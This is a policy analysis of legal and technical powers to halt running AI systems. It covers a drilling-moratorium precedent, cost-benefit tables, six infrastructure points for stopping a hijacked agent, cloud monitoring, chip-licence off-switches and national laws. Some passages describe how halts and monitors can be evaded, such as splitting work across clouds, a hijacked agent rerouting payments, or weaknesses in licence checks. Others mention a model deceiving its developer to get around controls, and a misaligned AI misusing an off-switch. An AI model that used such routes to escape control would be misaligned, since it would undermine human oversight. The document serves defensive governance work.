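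Officials would keep this power even if the bills were defeated, as the use of export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over the most advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A narrow statute with clear triggers could restrain officials better than current law does. Congress would also have to limit the older powers, or officials who disliked the new rules could go back to export law.

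### The deepwater drilling moratorium of 2010

An American court has blocked an order that stopped a whole class of operations after one of them failed. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven people and starting an enormous oil spill. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended drilling of all new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. Work had to stop on thirty-three wells that already had permits. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the industry, sued on 7 June, and other companies soon joined. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June.

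*Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, accepted that the law lets the government suspend drilling that threatens serious harm. But the court found that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily, because his department had not explained how its evidence supported so broad an order. The department's safety report dealt with Deepwater Horizon and BP, and did not analyse the danger from the other thirty-three wells. Most of the rigs with permits had passed an inspection after the explosion. The report discussed drilling below 1,000 feet, but the order applied below 500 feet, and the department never explained the difference. It had apparently not considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules.

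The department had also implied that outside experts supported its recommendations. Eight of those experts publicly said they disagreed with a six-month blanket moratorium, which the department had added after their final review.

Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, disagreed in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, arguing that after a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. Environmental groups that joined the case on the government's side also called the moratorium "prudent and finite" in their memorandum in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*.

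Both men have a point. A faulty part in one 747 may be in the others because they share a design, while drilling rigs differ. But the government did have some evidence of a common fault in rigs. In one study, the rams that are supposed to cut the drill pipe in an emergency failed on three of the six rigs tested. Feldman did not see how this justified a ban starting at 500 feet, but a failure in half the rigs tested is more worrying than his opinion suggests.

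For AI, the closest equivalent to grounding the 747s is halting every running copy of one model. The copies share any flaw in the model's weights, though they are not all equally dangerous. Halting every registered instance would also stop a school's timetable assistant because an unrelated company's agent had broken into a bank. Being on the same register is not evidence of a shared fault. Under the reasoning in *Hornbeck*, a regulator would need to show that the instances shared a dangerous feature, or that it could not yet tell which were dangerous and could not safely wait to find out.

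The government eventually had more success in court. On 12 July, three weeks after losing, Salazar issued a second drilling ban. The district court held his department in contempt for it, according to ELR, a legal reporting service. But in November 2012 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled that the second ban had not violated the injunction, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2012). The Fifth Circuit had earlier declined to decide whether the first injunction was correct, because Salazar had by then withdrawn the original moratorium. Feldman's reasoning is therefore one trial judge's preliminary view. An agency that loses in this way can also issue a new order.

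Feldman's opinion does not give a total cost for the moratorium. He put the number of jobs directly related to offshore operations at about 150,000, and the companies that sued employed more than 11,875 people, but these figures count jobs exposed to the moratorium, not jobs lost. Some of the companies had already lost contracts, and Feldman expected rigs to leave for other parts of the world. The moratorium covered only new drilling, so existing wells could keep producing. The Gulf's roughly 3,600 oil and gas structures supplied 31% of US oil. Halting all AI instances would be more like closing the producing wells as well.

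### What stops along with the instances

CyberScoop warns about banks, power grids and water systems, and The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) warns about the close connections between power grids and financial systems. Neither estimates the damage a halt would cause, which would depend on what the halted instances were doing and whether people could take over their work.

In a hospital whose agents write up consultations, schedule operations and send prescriptions to pharmacies, doctors could type their own notes and telephone the pharmacy for the first hour after a halt. By the second day there would be a backlog, which a hospital that had let its clerical staff go could not easily clear. A bank that used AI to screen payments for fraud would have to hold payments or let them through unchecked. A utility might lose its forecasts of electricity demand, though experienced staff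 could make rougher ones if enough of them were on shift. A hospital whose computers fail can usually send patients to another, but a general halt would affect everyone at once, so the other hospital would have the same problem.

A sudden stop can also leave tasks half done. Banks' databases guard against this by treating a transfer as a single operation that either happens completely or doesn't happen at all. An agent that works across several organizations' systems often has no such protection. For example, an agent switching a patient to a new drug might cancel the old prescription and be halted before it can order the new one. The patient would then have no medicine, even though each system had correctly recorded the instructions it received. An agent in a company's accounts department might pay a supplier and stop before recording the payment, so that whoever takes over pays again.

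One remedy is to let agents finish or undo their current task before they stop. This would be sensible for the hospital's agent but could be disastrous for a hijacked one, whose current task might be copying the patient records. The regulator would not be able to tell from a register which agents had been hijacked.

### When a halt costs more than it saves

Suppose officials believe there is a 5% chance that AI agents will cause $100 billion of harm, which makes the expected harm $5 billion. They estimate that halting every registered instance would prevent 30% of that harm, so the expected benefit is $1.5 billion. If the halt costs the economy $1 billion a day, its cost will exceed the expected benefit after a day and a half.

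The result depends heavily on which instances escape the halt. Some might escape because they run abroad, and others because their operators never registered them. The table compares the original case with three others.

| Case | Share of harm prevented | Expected benefit | Cost per day | Time until costs exceed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | 1.5 days |
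| Half the halted instances escape at random | 15% | $0.75 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.5 days |
| Mostly dangerous instances escape | 10% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | 12 hours |
| Only the suspected model stops | 20% | $1 billion | $0.05 billion | 20 days |

If instances escape at random, the halt prevents less harm and interrupts proportionately less useful work, so the break-even time stays the same. But escapes are unlikely to be random, because a hospital will register its agents and obey the order, while a criminal will do neither. In the third case, the halt interrupts as much useful work as before but prevents only a third as much harm, so it is worthwhile for half a day at most.

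The last row shows what a general halt adds to a targeted one. Halting only the suspected model prevents $1 billion of expected harm and costs $50 million a day. Extending the halt to everything else prevents another $500 million of expected harm but costs another $950 million a day, so the added cost exceeds the added benefit after about half a day. Officials could not use a targeted halt if they did not know which model was responsible.

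If the possible harm were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the benefit in the original example would be $150 billion, enough to justify a 150-day halt. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents is about the size of the possible harm and the 5%, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either. The calculation also assumes that the halt prevents the harm permanently. If officials restart everything without fixing the cause, they may only have postponed the harm.

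### Which safeguards would help

Supporters can answer some of these objections by adding safeguards. The most popular is a graduated response like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, and existing products offer similar control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, that can stop a single request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's whole account. MuleSoft claims that the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. Such controls make a narrow halt power much more practical, but they do less for a general one, because an official who knows which agent to stop has no reason to stop the rest. Slowing every instance would be milder than stopping them all, but it would slow a hospital's AI systems as much as an attacker's.

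A time limit would help more. In the example, a 24-hour general halt costs $1 billion, which is still less than its benefit if a day is long enough to prevent the harm. Officials could use the day to find the source of an attack and then replace the general order with a targeted one. *Hornbeck* suggests that the law should also prevent them from renewing the order on the same evidence.

Judicial review can take weeks. Feldman ruled fifteen days after Hornbeck sued, which is fast for a court, but by then the moratorium had been in force for 25 days. Anthropic waited about a month for its injunction. Even the AI Kill Switch Act's procedure for reconsidering an order could take a week. On the example's figures, a general halt would cost $7 billion in that week, against a benefit of $1.5 billion.

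Requiring a judge's approval before a halt avoids this problem. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has been promoting a bill under which an independent evaluator who finds a serious enough risk would report it to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model's release. That could work for a model that isn't on the market yet, but 72 hours is a long time when agents are already attacking. For systems that are already running, it might be better to let officials order an immediate halt that lapses after a day unless a judge extends it. The government would then have to produce evidence, although the judge would have little time to understand it.

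During a targeted halt, a service can fall back on another system, such as last year's version of the model. A general halt stops that version too, leaving only ordinary software and people, who lose the skill if they never practise. A regulator that wanted the option of a general halt would have to require essential services to rehearse working without AI, perhaps for a few hours every year, and these rehearsals would cost money.

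Exempting hospitals, banks and utilities would remove much of the collateral harm. It would also leave AI running in the places where a hijacked agent could do the most damage, and give every company a reason to call its work essential. A partial exemption seems more promising. A hospital's agents could keep working inside the hospital for a few hours while staff took over, but they would immediately lose access to outside systems. They could finish writing up consultations, but staff would have to phone prescriptions through to the pharmacy.

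## The case for stopping AI at the infrastructure it runs on

If a halt cuts off a hospital's agents from outside connections but they keep working inside the building, it has stopped only part of each agent. Perez expects any halt at a single point to be partial, and wants the law to require each firm involved to keep the ability to stop its own part. The law would also let a public authority order cloud companies and others who run the infrastructure to use that ability in an emergency. Some engineers would go further and build the stop mechanism into the chips.

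An infrastructure power could also help when officials don't know whose agent is causing the harm. An attack over the internet comes from a network address, which may lead officials to a hosting company before they have identified the AI company or the customer behind the agent.

### Six places to stop one agent

Perez lists six sites where a halt could take effect. A hypothetical agent that buys materials for a furniture maker illustrates what a halt at each site would do. Its program runs on a rented server and sends requests to a model in an AI company's data centre. One morning an attacker hijacks the agent. By noon it has paid €40,000 to a fake supplier and emailed 300 customers false bank details. The program is about to instruct the bank to pay another €15,000, and the bank has already accepted an instruction to pay €25,000 at midnight.

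The AI company controls the model and can stop it from responding to this customer. The program then gets no new instructions, but it still sends the pending €15,000 payment. If the furniture maker has arranged a backup model from another company, the program may switch to that and continue.

The next site is the program's interfaces to tools and services, such as the bank and email accounts. The furniture maker, as deployer, usually controls these. Cutting off the bank account blocks the €15,000 payment, but Perez warns that the program may try again, use another tool or find another route. It might email the bookkeeper and ask her to make the payment by hand. The bank could also refuse the program's requests, which would help if nobody at the furniture maker answered the phone.

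The furniture maker or its cloud company could instead shut down the server that runs the program. This would stop the emails, and the €15,000 payment if it hasn't gone out. But anyone with a copy of the program could start it on another server, and the AI company's model would stay available to whoever calls it.

Shutting down the model's servers, which the AI company typically controls, does little more to this agent than stopping the model's output. The program keeps running and can still send the payment. The main difference is that a shutdown also stops other customers' work on those servers.

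A chip maker or regulator might control the layer below the servers, the specialised processors that run the model. For now, governments control these chips mostly through export rules, which determine who can get them but don't affect chips that are already running. A built-in off-switch would stop the model along with every other job on the same chip. The furniture maker's program would probably keep running, because it is ordinary software on an ordinary server.

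The last site is the power supply, which the utility or the data centre can cut. Data centres usually have batteries and generators, so a utility would also need the operator to switch those off. Cutting all the power stops every machine in the building, but it may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and the program may be running in a different building.

None of these halts recovers the €40,000 or recalls the 300 emails. The midnight payment still goes out unless somebody asks the bank to cancel it. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot of stop".

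The order of the steps also matters. Here it would make sense to call the bank first, since the money is leaving from there, then freeze the program's server and copy its contents before shutting it down. Cutting the power first could destroy the evidence without stopping the midnight payment.

The list of six sites isn't complete either. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change. Perez counts this channel as another place to interrupt them. Closing it might have made it harder for the agents to work together, even if they had all kept running.

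### What Perez would put into law

The first of the two layers in Perez's proposal aims to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous system. Firms that control any of the sites would have to maintain the means to stop it and use them when ordered. In Perez's analysis of past incidents, when a stop was possible but nobody made one, the reason was usually a lack of technical means rather than legal authority. Supervising authorities and independent evaluators would also get an enforceable right to see the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system.

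Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, processors or power supply, though Sobel's British amendment would cover data centres. Perez would give an emergency power to the agency that oversees the system. The agency could order computing providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that carry agents' requests to interrupt a particular activity if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. It would give reasons for each order, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for resuming the activity. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and the companies affected could get a prompt review.

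This would fix two weaknesses of the AI Kill Switch Act, which allows an order only after an incident has occurred and sets no expiry date. It would not make the decision much easier, because officials would still have to judge what counts as serious and imminent, often from evidence that the AI company controls.

The agency would also have to coordinate firms that may never have dealt with one another. Perez wants an interruption plan in place before deployment, binding on everyone whose cooperation would be needed for a stop. The response to the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008, shows how hard it is to manage without one. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers had to contain it as volunteers, and one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

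Such a plan seems reasonable for a bank or a hospital, but it would be a lot of paperwork for every small firm that connects a model to its email. An agent may also later start using a service that the plan doesn't list.

The second layer deals with stops that fail or come too late, and it would help the furniture maker more. The law could require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects. If the bank held payments to new suppliers for a day, the furniture maker could cancel the €40,000 payment. The email to 300 customers could be held until a person approved it. Perez would limit these delays to actions dangerous enough to justify them and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

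This layer also includes older safeguards. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records where agents cannot alter them. An oven or other machine under an agent's control would need a manual stop that anyone present could use without a password. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to provide a minimum service during an interruption, and the regulator would need its own plan for working without the systems it might shut down.

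Delays and backups are a daily burden, because legitimate payments have to wait too. But unlike a halt order, they also work against an agent that nobody has registered or identified.

### What cloud companies can see and cut off

A power to stop AI at the infrastructure level could work soonest through cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) developed the idea that these companies could act as intermediaries for regulators by keeping records, checking customers and enforcing restrictions, much as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

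Cloud companies already collect, for billing, much of the information needed to estimate how much computing a customer does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the type of chips a customer uses, how many hours the chips run, how they are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to turn such records into an estimate of computing work. The cloud company multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds the chips were active, and the number of chips. A customer who runs 100 chips for a day at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

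That figure shows how much work a customer did, but not whether the work was running AI agents or forecasting the weather. Under the same proposal, cloud companies would report these totals to the US export-control agency twice a year. That may be enough to check compliance with export rules, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

Software can infer more from patterns of use. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative conditions, and notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to fool them. Running a model is different from training one, but suppose a classifier could detect running models with a 5% error rate in both directions. In a data centre with 10,000 AI jobs and 90,000 others, it would miss 500 AI jobs and wrongly flag 4,500 others. If a minister ordered the data centre to stop all its AI and it relied on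 this classifier, it would also stop thousands of ordinary programs. The classifier would probably miss the furniture maker's program, which looks like any other software.

A cloud company would have to examine the content of an agent's work to learn what the agent is doing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests automated monitoring of selected customers, with technical protections for their privacy. Doing this for customers who rent hardware to run their own models might have to wait for better confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's owner even while the machine processes it.

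Cutting off a customer is much easier. Cloud companies can suspend an account, limit its access to chips or refuse to run a particular model, and Ansari describes such controls as already in wide use. But the customer can move to another cloud company, and a business that owns its machines doesn't depend on one.

With customer-identity rules, a cloud company would know who is behind an account. Under the version in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), customers would have to prove who they are before getting computing power above a threshold. Cloud companies would log each customer's use under that identity, and regulators would inspect the logs. Ansari's description also covers a customer's real owners, key staff and stated purpose. A regulator could then contact the person behind a suspicious account and ask what else that person was running. A US executive order of October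 2023 required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

Most of these proposals are about training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the same companies also host running models, so identity and record-keeping duties could in principle apply there too. But the thresholds would be hard to adapt, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, while the furniture maker's agent needs only a cheap server and an account with an AI company. A threshold low enough to cover that agent would require an identity check for almost anyone who rents a server. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* acknowledges that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, already considers such rules incompatible with other regulation, including privacy law.

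### How a chip licence would work

Some engineers want chips that stop by themselves unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each AI chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks. Every block would control a simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as sending data in the right direction. The licence would work in five steps:

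1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, so the function it controls doesn't work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which goes to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authority uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If the signature is genuine, the block increases its allowance.
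5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its function until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip needs only the public key to check a signature, so it contains no secret that a thief could extract to forge licences.

In Petrie's design, a chip stops if it receives no signal, because an "off" signal might never arrive. A smuggled chip could be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet, but its allowance would still run out. To get around the system, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the functions they control, then repeat this on every other chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5% to the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

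The scheme would be slow as an emergency stop. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut chips down. If a regulator stopped renewing three-day licences on Monday morning, some chips could keep running until Thursday, long after the furniture maker's money had gone. The allowance counts operations rather than hours, so an owner could also make it last longer by running the chip more slowly.

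Shorter licences would speed up a halt, but they would also make accidents more likely and add to the authority's work. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, with every block renewing its licence twice a day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

A chip licence also stops everything on the chip, whoever the customer is. It therefore suits emergencies in which a government wants to stop particular chips, such as stolen ones or those in a data centre that is ignoring orders, but it is a poor way to stop one hijacked agent. Ansari describes a milder scheme from a RAND report, in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

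### Which controls exist today

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Deployable" means working systems exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. The third level covers mechanisms that need research and development, and the lowest covers speculative ideas with no clear path to a working version. The ratings are based on Ansari's own reading of published work, not on tests or a survey of experts. The table gives the ratings most relevant to a halt.

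| Control | Ansari's rating | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company suspends a customer | Deployable | In wide use |
| Cloud usage and billing records | Deployable | In use, but each company sees only its own customers |
| Identity checks for large customers | Near-term | A precedent in the revoked US order |
| Chip proves remotely what software it runs | Near-term for commercial use; needs research to withstand determined attackers | A commercial version on Nvidia's H100 |
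| Licence enforced by the chip | Needs research | Designs |
| Off-switches embedded in the chip | Needs research | Designs |
| Remote disabling of chips | Needs research; politically speculative | Designs |

When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had manufactured Petrie's off-switch or tested it against physical attacks. The same was true of a related design that puts a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's blocks could stay so small once designers added tamper protection. This concern is fair for attacks that disrupt the licence check, but it matters less for attacks that read secrets from the circuits, because Petrie's main design stores no secrets there.

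Ansari advises governments to fund research on such chips but not to pass laws that assume they exist. For domestic regulation, Ansari would rely mainly on cloud records, identity checks, account suspensions and licensing rules, and keep hardware off-switches for a future international treaty.

### Other customers, split workloads and old chips

Perez would require each order to specify the activity it stops, to protect a data centre's other customers. That should work where a cloud company can suspend one account or shut down one customer's share of a machine. It works much less well for orders aimed at chips or electricity, so officials should normally try those last. Even suspending one account can do great damage if the account belongs to an AI company that serves thousands of other businesses.

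An operator can also divide work among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, could in theory have hidden its training by splitting it into 58 separate jobs. Agents are probably even easier to spread out, since many instances can work independently. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies share information to catch customers who do this. Sharing would expose a customer who used the same name everywhere, but it would help much less against one who used several false identities or servers in a country that doesn't take part.

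Open-weight models weaken the cloud approach further, because people can run them without the large cloud companies. Perez's list of sites has an advantage over proposals that rely only on clouds or chips, because an agent on somebody's own computer still needs a bank to move money, and the bank can refuse. The bank's refusal doesn't help if the agent only needs to attack a badly protected network.

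Chips already in use have no built-in off-switch. Ansari cites an estimate that developing built-in controls would take between 18 months and four years, and that enough chips would have them after another four years. If chip makers began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Petrie has also proposed a quicker version that uses firmware, the software built into a device, on existing security hardware, but concedes that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. Another reply is that old chips fall behind, so the most capable models would in time run mostly on new ones.

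This assumes that a few companies will continue to make the most advanced chips, because governments can require an off-switch only from manufacturers they can influence. Ansari expects new factories and better ways of spreading training across ordinary network connections to erode this influence by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. In the pessimistic case, governments would lose it at about the time the off-switches became common.

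### Who would hold the keys

Whoever issued the chip licences could stop a large share of the world's AI by letting them expire. Ansari thinks that power is a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because countries that import chips will resist giving it to the United States or any other producer. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of international controls often take as their model, inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch them off remotely.

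The usual reply is to share control by requiring several governments to sign each licence. The effect depends on how many must sign. If five governments hold keys and all five must approve, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If any three can approve, stopping the chips takes three refusals. This lower threshold prevents a single government from abusing the halt, but it also lets three governments keep dangerous chips running over the objections of the other two.

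The keys would also need protection. A thief who stole enough of them could license any chip, and if somebody destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie therefore recommends encrypted backups in several places and different keys for different batches of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a misaligned AI could use an off switch to shut down other AI systems.

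A power over cloud companies would be less dangerous in this respect, because people at each company would have to carry out the order and could challenge it. But a few companies dominate the cloud market, so orders to three or four of them could stop much of a country's AI within hours. The power would still need the expiry dates and prompt review that Perez proposes.

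## How far existing law lets a regulator order a halt

No regulator in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam, China, the United States or Britain has a clear power to stop every AI system in the country at once. Several can stop an individual system, usually after finding that its provider broke the law. The closest powers to a general halt are a South Korean rule on emergency shutdowns, a temporary Vietnamese power over older systems, and a 2004 British emergency statute that was not written for AI.

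### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez's survey counted three kinds of binding provision: a public authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the ability to stop. The seven instruments that contain at least one are the EU's AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a running system. The other four act on a service or a customer's right to use it.

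The figure of seven out of forty understates how common binding provisions are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards or company commitments, most of them non-binding. If the chatbot laws are counted as one, seven of the sixteen national and regional instruments have a binding provision. The survey also excludes laws that weren't written for AI, such as those granting general emergency powers.

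The table lists the main powers in force that a public authority could use.

| Power | Who may order | Trigger | Who must act | What stops | Reach of one order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI systems | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The system breaks the AI Act, or is high-risk and dangerous anyway | Usually the provider | Sale or use of the system | One system |
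| EU, models | European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | The model's provider | Availability of the model | One model |
| South Korea, 2020 rule | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Developers, providers and users | The technology or service | No stated limit |
| South Korea, AI law | Minister of Science and ICT | An investigation finds a violation | The company | The violation, which may mean the service | One company |
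| Vietnam, incidents | The competent state agency | A serious incident | Developers and providers | The system | One system |
| Vietnam, older systems | The state AI authority | Risk of serious harm | Whoever operates them | The systems | Possibly many |
| China, both sets of rules | The relevant regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | The provider | The service | One service |

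### The European Union

The AI Act is a product-safety law, so its powers resemble those for dealing with unsafe consumer goods. Article 79 covers systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*). A national authority evaluates the system and, if it finds a violation, requires the company to correct the problem, withdraw the system or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can itself restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Authorities should pay particular attention to vulnerable groups (European Commission, summary in *Article 79*).

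Article 80 lets an authority challenge a provider's claim that its system isn't high-risk, and Article 81 settles disputes between member states over national measures. Article 82 applies to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation, and can also lead to a recall.

Perez points out that none of these powers lets an authority use the stop button that the Act requires in high-risk systems, but a recall could have almost the same effect, because Article 3(16) defines it to include disabling a system's use. The EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which also applies to AI systems, lists making a product inoperable among the corrective actions an authority can require. So an authority could probably make a provider switch off a particular system. But the definition of recall covers systems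 "made available to deployers", so it may not reach agents that a company runs only for itself, as OpenAI was doing in July.

The larger problem for now is that the main rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk rules apply, providers have far fewer obligations to violate. The rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful that an authority can use Article 82 before they apply.

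Even after 2027, these articles might not cover a coding agent that started breaking into other companies' networks. Writing code is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so Article 82 wouldn't normally apply. Under Article 79, the authority would have to find a rule that the provider had broken, and most rules for ordinary AI systems concern matters such as manipulation, labelling and, from December 2026, sexual images made without consent.

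The Commission has a better route through the model the agent runs on. Article 93(1)(c) allows it to order a provider to limit the supply of its general-purpose model, take the model off the market or recall it. The Omnibus did not change this power. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act defines recall only for AI systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model would mean for businesses that have built their own agents on it.

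Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. The code counts losing the ability to shut a model down as one of those risks. But the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If an insurer builds a claims agent on another company's model, the national authority supervises the agent. If the insurer instead buys a finished agent from the company that made the model, the AI Office supervises that company and the national authority still supervises the insurer. A national authority that suspects a provider supervised by the AI Office can ask the office to step in, but the office has up to four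 months to say whether it will.

The AI Office has the powers of a national authority, including the power to order systems withdrawn or recalled, and must notify the authority in each affected country before using them. It can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, that is about €6.8 million a day. Halting every AI system in the Union would still require the AI Office and the authorities of 27 countries to make a separate decision on each system.

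### Stops that the AI Act leaves to companies

The Act leaves the fastest stops to private parties. Under Article 14(4)(e), a provider must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state". Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used according to the instructions. The deployer must also tell the provider and the national authority. Perez objects that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer often has no independent way to learn of the danger.

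These duties can also fall on a company that doesn't run the model. A firm that puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider, even though the original firm may still run the model. The Omnibus specifies what the original firm must give the new provider, including information about known failures and access for testing, but it doesn't add a duty to help stop the system.

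Both duties are among the rules postponed to 2027 and 2028, and many systems will be exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the Omnibus's preamble, a system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was sold or supplied before the rules applied. A company could therefore sell one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 and thousands of identical ones in 2029, and none would need a stop button. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often.

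### South Korea and Vietnam

The broadest power in Perez's survey is in South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. Under Article 60, which dates from 2020, the head of any central government agency may ask developers, providers and users to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients must comply unless there is good cause not to. The agency doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. The article doesn't limit how many people the agency can ask, so in principle it could send the same request to every AI company in the country.

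This power would be hard to use in practice. The government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company could receive a request it cannot carry out, and might well claim that as good cause for not complying. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no one body is in charge. Two agencies could send conflicting requests about the same system. The trigger also excludes purely financial harm, such as agents emptying bank accounts.

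South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Under Article 40, the Minister of Science and ICT may, after an investigation, order a company to stop or correct a violation of its safety duties. A company that offered AI for a high-impact use without assigning anyone to oversee it might have to stop offering it until it assigned someone. But this power would not apply to a company whose system became dangerous without any violation. The law mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision on research funding.

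Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the competent agency can require a suspension or recall when necessary. The agency can act only after an incident, but it doesn't have to give the company a chance to fix the problem first, whereas a national authority usually does under Article 79 of the EU AI Act.

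Article 35 gives the authority Vietnam's only power to act before an incident, but it covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect. These systems have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authority can ask for their suspension or termination if it determines that they pose a risk of serious harm. The power is therefore due to expire within a year. The article refers to systems in the plural, so one finding might cover a whole group.

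### China

China's AI rules were written mainly to control information. Under Article 21 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

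Article 30 of the 2026 measures, which cover AI services that imitate human interaction, follows a similar sequence. Regulators may also suspend new user registrations, and in serious cases they order the provider to stop the service. For a large company, that order is a much greater threat than the fines, which are at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) even when someone's health has suffered.

These orders stop a service but not the model behind it. If regulators suspended a companion app, its provider could keep using the same model in a customer-service agent. Each order also requires a violation by a particular provider. Article 24 of the 2026 measures places a broader duty on the provider, which must limit or stop the service and store the relevant records if it discovers a major security threat. Perez found no other binding rule in the survey on what to preserve during a stop.

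For a wider halt, the Chinese government would probably use more general laws. The Cybersecurity Law allows it to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with the State Council's approval. Such a restriction would cut off many agents, and everyone else in the area, from the services they use.

### AI laws in the United States

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a running system. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order assigns security tasks to five senior officials but puts none of them in charge. The White House accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary. It recommends audits and doesn't mention halting AI systems.

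State laws mostly require companies to report problems to the government. California and New York both count it as a reportable incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The New York law takes effect in January 2027. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither state gives the authority that receives the report the power to interrupt the model, even if the report shows that the model is evading its developer's controls.

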